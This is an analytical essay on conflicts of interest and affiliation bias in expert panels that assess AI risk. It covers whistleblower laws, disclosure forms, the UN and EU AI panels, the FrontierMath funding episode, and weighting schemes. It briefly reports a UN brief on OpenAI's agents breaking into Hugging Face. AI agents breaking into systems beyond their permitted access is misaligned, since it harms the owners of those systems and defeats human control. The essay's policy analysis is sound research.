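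Senator Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, apply to any substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. It would also protect reports to officials and managers, not to the press. Congress had apparently not passed it by August 2026, when the site that published Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) was still asking readers to sign a petition for it. Since Anthropic listed, it has also been subject to a federal law protecting employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud, which could help someone who believed the company had misled investors about a risk. OpenAI's staff generally can't rely on that law until their company lists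 too.

The EU's general whistleblowing rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. They protect former staff, contractors and job applicants as well as employees. They also protect some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. But they cover only reports of breaches of EU law, and courts in member states handle retaliation claims, so the rules give little protection to an engineer in San Francisco.

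All of these laws protect people who report a danger or a violation. An employee who tells a newspaper that the company worries about the wrong risks is offering an opinion, and an American employer can usually dismiss someone for expressing it.

### How to measure what staff hold back

Comparing current and former lab staff's answers to an anonymous survey with what they say in public would answer much of the question. Field and colleagues interviewed only 11 people who had worked at a frontier lab, too few for this purpose. But 1,334 of Anthropic's staff answered the company's own survey about AI's future, so enough people might take part if an outside team ran the survey and no employer could see individual answers.

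The team could ask all the staff it invites to rank the same risks, randomly assigning one group to answer anonymously and the other to answer for publication under their names. If 35% of the anonymous group but only 25% of the named group put extinction first, the gap would suggest that some people hide that view. The most frightened people would probably refuse to answer under their names, so the team would also have to compare how many in each group refused.

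Some staff might not trust a promise of anonymity. A *list experiment* avoids asking them directly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have a serious concern about AI risk that I would not express publicly while working here". If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 2.0, about 40% of staff have such a concern, and nobody has revealed their own answer. The method needs a large sample. Even with 500 people in each group, the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points.

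Asking former employees the same questions would show whether people become more candid after they leave. But those who leave would differ from those who stay, so the best comparison would follow the same people from before they leave until after they have sold their shares.

Past events might give a quicker, rougher answer. Researchers could collect what former OpenAI employees posted in the year before the company released them from nondisparagement and in the year after, and compare it with posts by people who had left other labs. They could also use Anthropic's lock-up dates. If public warnings from its staff and former staff jump soon after the big release of shares in early 2027, some of them had probably been holding back because of money, unless alarming news about AI came out at the same time.

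## What disclosing interests does and does not correct

Readers can allow for an expert's ties only if they know about them. In the earlier invented example about AI escaping control, a paid advocate raised a listener's confidence from 20% to 27%, while a disinterested expert raised it from 20% to 50%. If the listener can't tell which of the two is speaking and thinks both equally likely, the weight of the testimony is 0.85 ÷ 0.4, or about 2.1, and confidence rises to 35% whichever one is speaking. The listener then trusts the advocate too much and the disinterested expert too little, so disclosure also helps experts with nothing to declare. But it helps them only if listeners make roughly the right allowance for what they learn, and experiments suggest that listeners often fail to do so.

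### What a useful declaration contains

A useful declaration names the funder and gives the conditions and the amount, preferably as a share of the expert's income to show how far they depend on it. A note that an expert "receives philanthropic support" hardly helps. A funder might choose the question, see results early, review the design (as the Delphi study's bank sponsor did) or require the recipient to keep its name secret. For someone who has left a lab, the most important condition may be a promise not to criticise the company.

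A declaration should list equity separately, with the company, the rough value and the date when the holder can sell. Past employers matter partly because people often keep shares after they leave. The declaration should also include unpaid roles, such as sitting on a charity's board or advising a campaign.

For example, a panel might list someone as an "independent researcher". A full declaration for this invented person could say that they received $140,000 from Coefficient Giving in 2025, about 80% of their income, with no conditions on publication. It could add that they worked for OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, still hold shares worth over $1 million, and are an unpaid adviser to a campaign for licensing advanced models. A reader who knew this would weigh the person's opinion on licensing differently, though none of it shows that the person is wrong.

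### Who gets to see the forms

Scientific bodies differ in how much they publish about their experts' interests. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) compare three. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, puts each expert's disclosure form in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. Experts for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) disclose their interests on confidential forms, which a standing committee reviews.

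Under the European system, a journalist who doubts a drug's approval can check, without asking the agency, whether a committee member has ties to its maker. The WHO gives readers the interests that bear on one report, but this makes it harder to follow an expert from panel to panel. The IPCC's committee can ask for details that people would hesitate to publish, but outsiders have to trust its judgement. That trust would be hard to ask for in AI safety, where the people best able to judge a tie to a donor or lab often have the same tie.

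The IPCC (2024) also defines a conflict narrowly, as a chance of "direct and material gain" from what one of its reports concludes, so someone who sincerely holds a view and won't personally profit from it has no conflict. They may still be biased, and the IPCC tries to balance biases when it selects people. Its policy also leaves out interests that have expired and can't reasonably affect current behaviour. If an AI panel copied these rules, a former OpenAI researcher would probably have something to declare only if they still held shares in the company.

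### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Its 40 members, chosen from over 2,600 applicants according to the panel's FAQ page, serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

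The founding resolution (79/325), the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose "all conflicts of interest", which can include financial, professional and personal interests. Members must keep disclosing them after their appointment, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Under the resolution, donors' contributions should be public, but it has no such provision for members' declarations.

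An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only encouraged candidates to disclose actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest. In the United Nations (2025) draft of 24 June, negotiators tightened the rule by changing "encourages" to "requires", but loosened it by dropping the three adjectives. Most of the later complaints concern perceived conflicts, meaning those that outsiders would suspect whether or not they exist.

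When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, before the panel had published anything, Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A disclosure form limited to companies and foundations would miss a tie to a government. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. He also points out that governments let the panel write its own rules of procedure, whereas member states decide the rules of the climate and biodiversity panels, including their policies on conflicts of interest. Oweke had himself helped create the panel, having negotiated its founding resolution on behalf of 134 developing countries.

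When Ressa briefed the Assembly in June, she said that the pull of governments and of a heavily industry-funded field doesn't disappear just because 40 experts sit around a table (United Nations, transcript of *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). She added that the panel had felt that pull and "held the line". At the same meeting, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for the panel's retreats.

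The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) acknowledges financial and in-kind support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund. It also states that every panel member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. A member could keep that promise and still own shares in an AI lab.

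A week later, Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel had not published amounts, conditions, the split between money and in-kind support, or declarations by individual members. They wrote that the omissions were a reason for itemised disclosure, "not evidence of capture". They also asked for a standing conflict-of-interest committee, because they don't think disclosure alone is enough.

They also found that the report emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some prominent panel members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they object that without a published method for choosing topics, readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the panel's membership. The report's executive summary only partly fits this description, because its account of risks starts with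 AI-generated child abuse material, deepfake sexual violence and chatbots linked to deaths, and turns to catastrophe afterwards. Since the panel published no explicit ranking, the report can be read either way, which supports the request for a method.

The critics disclosed interests of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Her group, the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is one of the donors the critics discuss. These ties suggest no obvious motive for attacking the panel, and the article criticises the outlet's funder for its roots in technology wealth. But the disclosure gives no amounts or conditions either, so it would not meet the standard the critics propose for the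 UN.

On 21 September the panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Four days later the journalist Nafeez Ahmed alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic. At least one such tie was already public. Bengio is co-president of the nonprofit LawZero, whose early backers included Jaan Tallinn (an investor in Anthropic) and Open Philanthropy (which had given money to OpenAI).

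The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to Ahmed's headline. This is a smaller admission than it sounds, because the UN's rules treat a conflict as something a member declares, not as misconduct. The UN's public defence relies on those rules. Secretary-General António Guterres had told members that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help to keep their advice "impartial and trusted", according to a United Nations press release. The UN's announcement of the September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the UN secretariat doesn't direct the panel's science or review or approve its findings. This addresses concerns about UN officials, but not about donors. Outsiders can't check the safeguards on members' interests either, since the United Nations' *Panel Members* page gives each person's background, and usually an employer,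 but no declarations.

To show that a tie had biased the panel, a critic would need to say which way it should have pushed the findings and then check whether they lean that way. If donors with stakes in the labs wanted to protect them, the brief should have been mild in its criticism. Instead, the panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and questioned how companies train their agents. The brief is more consistent with donors wanting to make loss of control a priority, since that was its subject. But a panel with no such donors might well have chosen the same subject after that summer's break-in.

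Readers can also look for bias in a report without knowing about funding. Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) bases its criticism on the July report's wording, which anyone can check. Disclosure matters more for what readers can't see, such as the topics the panel considered and left out. Unfounded suspicion can also do damage. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a global network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report however competent its panel. Publishing the forms would not stop such allegations, but it would let the panel answer them with specifics.

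### FrontierMath and late disclosure

An accurate disclosure can come too late for the people who needed it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, hundreds of original mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

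In January 2025 a contributor using the name Meemi complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. Epoch had told some of them that a lab was paying, but not which one. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Epoch held back the rest for independent testing.

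Contributors here needed to know the conditions of the funding, including secrecy and access to the problems, as well as the funder's name, before they started work. Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, reported that six contributors had not known OpenAI would have access that other labs lacked, and that most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. Someone who thinks labs are racing towards disaster might reasonably refuse to help one of them measure its progress.

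None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it differed from the version OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had used more computing power. The late disclosure did make an innocent explanation harder to believe.

### Experiments on disclosure

In the best-known experiment on disclosure, disclosing a conflict of interest made advice worse. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess the value of coins in glass jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and got advice from another student, who had looked at it more closely and knew that the value lay between $10 and $30. Guessers earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In one version, guessers learned that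 their adviser gained from high guesses.

| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Average guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00, but guessers subtracted only $2.67 more than they would have without it, so their guesses ended up $1.33 higher. Disclosure increased advisers' earnings and reduced guessers' earnings.

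Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may expect listeners to discount their advice, so they give higher estimates to compensate. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found the pattern again with estimates of house prices and reported evidence for both explanations.

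These were brief encounters between strangers with no reputation to protect, and the advisers couldn't refuse the conflict of interest. When Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers refuse it in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), those who would have to disclose the conflict turned it down more often than those who wouldn't. This may be the strongest argument for disclosure in AI, where a researcher can decline a lab's shares and a panel can choose a different sponsor.

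The comparison with AI is loose in other ways. A grantee doesn't earn more for each percentage point they add to the chance of extinction, so the temptation to exaggerate is weaker. But people who read AI experts' rankings get less practice at discounting them than the guessers did, because they won't learn whether an expert ranked extinction too high as soon as the guessers learned what the jars were worth.

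Professionals don't discount consistently either. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues had 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigour and funding. The odds that doctors would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. They marked down rigorous company trials as well as weak ones, although a well-designed trial should need less discounting. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), Leslie John and colleagues found no detectable difference between the ratings medical journal reviewers gave papers when they saw the authors' declared interests and when they didn't.

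Readers can learn an expert's interests from a disclosure, but not how much to discount the expert's claims. If AI experts declared their donors, some readers would probably ignore the declaration, and others would dismiss an argument they could have checked for themselves.

### Whether to declare membership of a movement

Critics of AI safety often care less about a particular grant than about ties to effective altruism, which may involve no money. A disclosure form limited to income would miss a volunteer who has run a campus group for years and may lose friends by changing their mind. It would also miss someone who gives unpaid advice to a campaign against facial recognition.

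There is some precedent for asking experts to disclose interests whether or not they have profited from them. The UN resolution covers "personal interests", and the WHO's form includes a question about positions, paid or unpaid, in which the expert would be expected to defend a point of view on the subject.

The main argument against making experts declare their moral commitments is that a belief is not a conflict of interest, a distinction the IPCC also makes. Readers might treat a declared commitment as a fault, when almost everyone who studies discrimination or extinction cares about it for moral reasons. Declaring ties to a movement could also expose experts to attacks like those on safety advocates in September 2026, and an expert from an authoritarian country might risk much worse by declaring a political affiliation. Partly for this reason, EU data protection law gives special protection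 to information about people's political opinions and philosophical beliefs.

Membership in effective altruism is also hard to define, because the movement has no official membership list. Some people have pledged a tenth of their income to charity, some have attended one conference, and others agree with most of the ideas but reject the name. Honest people with the same ties would fill in a disclosure form differently, and someone who wanted to hide a tie could truthfully say that they had never joined anything.

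Asking about roles instead of beliefs avoids most of these problems. A form could ask whether, in the past five years, an expert had advised an organisation that campaigns or makes grants on AI, sat on its board, organised one of its local groups, or spoken for it in public. Outsiders can check these answers, and the same questions apply to effective altruist charities, the AI Now Institute, trade unions and industry associations. Experts could answer in confidence if publishing their answers would put their safety at risk. The form would miss a committed believer who has never held a role, but a question about membership would also miss that person if they had never joined an organisation.

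## Designing and reporting expert panels to limit affiliation bias

Readers are poor at adjusting for the interests that experts declare, so it helps if panel organisers limit the effect of affiliation themselves. They decide whom to invite, what to ask, who may answer which question and how to report the answers. No single one of these decisions deals with all four problems of selection, influence, composition and speech constraints.

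### Whom to invite

Organisers first need to define the people their panel is supposed to represent precisely enough to list them, for example as "everyone who published at least two papers on any of these 24 risks between 2016 and 2025". If the definition is just "AI experts", nobody can tell who is missing. A ten-year window includes researchers who have since left the field for lack of funding, which reduces the composition effect. But it misses people who never got a first grant, and it doesn't change what members came to believe at work or what they dare to say.

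The definition of an expert can also favour some risks over others. In June 2026 the EU appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to help enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. Two of the areas are about cybersecurity, two include loss of control, and one includes discrimination. These criteria are reasonable for a body that advises on the most capable models, but it would be a mistake to treat a ranking by its members as the view of AI experts in general.

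Once organisers have a list, they can draw names from it at random and record how many people reply. They may still want to use nominations or a public form to find people the list missed, but they should report those answers separately. For example, the 2026 Delphi study has no response rate for about 40% of its panel. If its organisers recorded how each person joined, they could check whether those members rated the risks differently from the rest. Known response rates help organisers keep the panel from adding a selection effect, but they don't correct for the selection that sorted people into jobs beforehand.

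Zenner (2025) reports in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that hundreds of people applied through the EU's open call for the panel. A response rate would mean little for an open call, but the Commission could publish how many applicants and appointees came from each type of employer. Outsiders could then see whether its choices favored some types of employer over others.

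### Caps on employers and funders

A cap on the share of panel seats held by one organisation's staff limits how far that organisation can move the result. Suppose 30% of experts elsewhere put loss of control among their top three risks, but everyone at one institute does. If the institute's staff hold a quarter of the seats, the panel's figure is 47.5%. If a cap holds them to 5% of the seats, it is 33.5%. The cap has the same effect whether the institute hired people for that view or they picked it up at work, so it limits both selection and influence effects. It doesn't bring back people who have left the field or help anyone speak more freely.

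The EU panel's caps apply to nationality, not affiliation. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel can have at most 60 members. Each country in the EU or the European Economic Area gets at least one seat, if a suitable candidate applies, and no more than three. People from these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, objected that requiring an expert from every country, even ones as small as Malta and Cyprus, makes it harder to appoint the people who know most about advanced AI.

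Neither the regulation nor the call limits how many members may share an employer or a funder. According to the University of Cambridge, three current and two former members of one of its research centres joined the panel. Five people out of 60 can't dominate a panel, and colleagues often disagree, but the nationality caps, which were meant to ensure variety, didn't prevent this clustering because the five all have different nationalities. The UN's AI panel allows no more than two members with the same affiliation, so it would presumably have had to turn away one of the centre's three current members.

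Caps on funders are harder to apply, because one foundation may pay people at dozens of institutions. Organisers would also have to decide whether to count travel grants or grants to a panellist's department. The EU's application form covers research support to applicants and their institutions over the past five years, including fellowships and non-financial support, so the Commission already has much of the information it would need for a funder cap.

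Panels can also share members. Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN's. The European Commission reports that the EU panel's members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Both names also appear in the author list of the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, along with those of two other EU panel members. Agreement among these panels about a risk is weaker evidence than agreement among groups with no members in common.

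### Excluding people with ties

Some organisers exclude people with certain ties. During their two-year term, members of the EU panel may not work for a provider of AI systems or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban doesn't cover past jobs or philanthropic money. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, is a member. So is Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

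The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted a stricter approach. Its letter to the Commission, published as *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argues that AI companies have spent so much on think tanks and universities that officials can't manage the resulting conflicts. It quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The council also warned that companies could get decisions overturned in court if the panel wasn't objectively impartial. It suggested that experts with conflicts could join the EU's advisory forum instead.

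Zenner answered this kind of argument by saying that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry, through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. Zenner considers these ties acceptable if enough panel members have none and the panel is impartial as a group.

A strict ban on panelists with conflicts of interest could exclude many experts. In *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues (2013) checked the 254 people who wrote 45 Danish medical guidelines against a public register and found that 135 (53%) had conflicts of interest. The share may be higher in AI, since 84% of the computer science professors in Abdalla and Abdalla's study had past or present ties to large technology companies. A ban would also exclude the people most likely to have worked with unreleased models.

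*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise before the UN settled its rules. A core committee of 15 to 20 experts would have no current ties to industry or government. Working groups of similar size could each include up to three people with industry ties, and companies and civil society would advise through separate councils. This would keep some industry knowledge on the panel while limiting industry's votes. But a committee made up only of one foundation's grantees would satisfy both this rule and the EU's.

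Excluding someone from a panel removes their answer whether selection, influence or limits on what they can say produced it. Exclusion can't undo funding's effect on who is in the pool of experts, and it may make that effect worse by shrinking the pool further.

### Separating the sponsor from the design

A sponsor can affect a ranking by helping to choose the list of risks. If the list has six kinds of rogue AI and one entry for all discrimination, the votes of panelists worried about rogue AI may split six ways, or panelists may infer from the six entries that rogue AI is more important.

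*Reporting of conflicts of interest and of sponsorship of guidelines in anaesthesiology* summarises the advice for medical panels, which is that industry shouldn't fund a guideline directly, the sponsor shouldn't influence its content, and the chair should have no conflicts of interest. For a panel on AI risk, similar safeguards would mean that the sponsor commits a fixed sum before anyone drafts the questions, has no right to review them, and sees the results when everyone else does. The Delphi study's safeguards against sponsor influence started too late, because the bank that paid for the study had already reviewed its design.

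The organisers' employer may depend on the sponsor too. Of 95 organisations that produced medical guidelines in 2012, 60 reported receiving money from drug or device companies, according to *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*. An institute that hopes for another grant may avoid questions its sponsor would dislike, even if the sponsor never sees a draft. Joint funding from donors who disagree, such as Coefficient Giving and the Humanity AI foundations, would reduce that temptation.

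A firewall keeps the sponsor from influencing the questions, but it doesn't limit the influence of members' own employers and funders or stop donors from paying for panels on some risks and not others.

### Anonymous ratings and recusal

Anonymity addresses constraints on what experts can say. If the organisers keep names separate from answers, a lab employee can rate the concentration of power in AI companies as the top risk without the employer finding out.

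Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They say that collecting ratings anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits how much individual interests could influence the results. These measures do limit the influence of pressure from employers or senior colleagues. But a panellist who owns shares in a lab can skew an anonymous rating just as easily, and averaging it with the others makes the bias harder to notice.

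Anonymity can also undermine *recusal*, in which members sit out questions that touch their own interests. The American College of Chest Physicians tried to combine anonymity with recusal when it revised its guidelines on blood clots. In February 2011, 67 panellists met to settle nine disputed recommendations by anonymous electronic vote. The organisers told them repeatedly not to vote where they had a conflict, such as payments from a drug's maker or co-authorship of a trial on the question. Neumann and colleagues (2014, *Clinical Practice Guidelines*) asked the panellists how they had behaved and searched their publications for declared conflicts. In seven of the eight votes where they found conflicts, only 5% to 33% of the members with conflicts had abstained because of them.

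In the other vote, all 14 did, possibly because one panellist had called out "You are conflicted" to another during the discussion. True compliance may have been somewhat higher than these figures, since some conflicts in the publications may have been out of date.

In two of the votes, enough conflicted members voted that they might have changed the outcome. For example, heparin injections beat aspirin plus a compression device by nine votes, and 18 conflicted members voted. But four of them had ties only to aspirin's manufacturer, five only to heparin manufacturers and nine to both, so it is unclear which side gained. Software could solve the enforcement problem by blocking conflicted members from voting on a question and hiding everyone else's votes. Neumann's group was building such a tool.

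Recusal suits the EU panel fairly well because many of its tasks concern particular companies' models. Applicants who declare an interest can still be appointed, but the Commission can refuse to appoint someone with a conflict, keep them out of certain meetings or drafting work, or require them to abstain from a discussion or vote. The panel needs a majority of its members to warn the AI Office about a model. A member with shares in the company that makes the model can sit out that decision and still help with others.

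Recusal works less well for a ranking of risks, because members can change a risk's rank without rating it. A lab employee recused from rating "power centralisation" could push it down the list by scoring every other risk higher. Most AI risks also affect a frontier lab's interests in some way, so its staff might have nothing left to rate. Where recusal does work, it addresses the same causes of bias as exclusion, but only on one question, and it doesn't correct for the effects of panel composition.

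### Whether conflict rules changed medical advice

The ninth edition of the blood-clot guidelines replaced many of the eighth edition's strong recommendations with weak ones. Methodologists who were largely free of conflicts of interest led each section, according to CHEST's *Introduction to the Ninth Edition*. Agoritsas, Neumann and colleagues (2017), in *Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology heavily impacts on the strength*, attribute the shift to both the conflict rules and the new methods.

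It is hard to say how much the conflict rules contributed. Earlier editions had relied on trials that counted clots found only by screening, most of which never make a patient ill. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit* explains that the ninth edition rated that evidence lower. That change alone could have weakened many recommendations, and panellists with conflicts might have reached the same conclusions under the new standard.

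Comparisons of individual votes suggest that recusal would usually make little difference. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, pooled 17,816 votes by members of drug and device advisory committees. Members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approval as members without them (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.21). If half of the unconflicted members favour a drug, about 57% of the conflicted members would. On a committee of 12 with four conflicted members, that difference adds an average of about 0.3 votes for approval, which would change the result only if the vote were very close. The difference may also be a selection effect rather than a result of the conflicts.

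The same review includes one study of a conflict of interest that comes from profession rather than payment, which is closer to the dispute about AI risks. It found that guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening. But the study covered only 12 guidelines, and the confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.92 to 4.77, so there could be no true difference or a very large one.

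### One panel, three results

Suppose a panel of 200 people has 120 members from safety organisations, 50 academics and 30 company staff. In the safety group, 60% rank loss of control among their top three risks, as do 20% of each of the other groups. That makes 88 people (72 + 10 + 6), or 44% of the panel. The organisers could report that figure or give the groups different weights. They could also leave out each group in turn to see how much the result depends on it.

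| Whose answers count | Safety weight | Academic weight | Company weight | Loss of control in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per member | 60% | 25% | 15% | 44% |
| Equal weight per group | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33% |
| Weights of 10%, 60% and 30% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 24% |
| Without safety organisations | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 20% |
| Without academics | 80% | 0% | 20% | 52% |
| Without company staff | 71% | 29% | 0% | 48% |

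No expert's answers change between these rows. If 35% of every group put false information in their top three, loss of control would rank above false information in the first row and below it in the next two.

None of the weightings is neutral. With one vote per member, the result depends on how many people from each group joined. With equal weight per group, it depends on how the organisers define the groups. If they split the academics into computer scientists and social scientists who answered alike, there would be four groups and the result would be 30%. If they split the safety organisations into technical and policy groups instead, it would be 40%.

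Weighting each group by its size in the field still requires a decision about who belongs to the field. Staff of safety organisations might make up a tenth of the people who publish on AI and more than half of those who study its risks full time. Election pollsters can weight their samples to match the electorate because the law defines who may vote, but no law defines whose judgement about AI risks counts, or how much. Panel organisers could base the weights on past accuracy only for short-term forecasts, such as the number of cyberattacks next year.

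Organisers can at least choose their main weighting before they see the answers, explain it, and publish each group's results so that readers can apply their own weights. They should also report how much the weighting reduces precision. With weights of 10%, 60% and 30%, one academic counts as much as 14 people from safety organisations. If the members were random samples of their groups, the margin of error would rise from about six percentage points to eight.

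Publishing results by affiliation shows the combined gap produced by selection, influence and speech constraints, but not how much each contributed. It also can't show a composition effect, because people who left the field aren't in the results, and weighting can't correct for a group with no members. If only nine panellists work at frontier labs, a breakdown by lab and speciality could reveal who gave which answer, so organisers may have to merge small groups or withhold some details.

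Recalculating the results without certain groups can also show the side effects of an exclusion rule. In this example, a ban like the EU's on company staff would raise the figure for loss of control from 44% to 48%. Supporters of such a ban usually want to protect the panel from industry, but here it would also give the safety organisations a larger share of the vote.

Organisers should run the same check on funders. Suppose that 80 of the 120 people from safety organisations depend on one foundation, and that 60 of those 80 put loss of control in their top three. Excluding all 80 would lower the panel's figure from 44% to 23%. The drop wouldn't prove bias, but readers would know how much the figure depends on people with the same funder.
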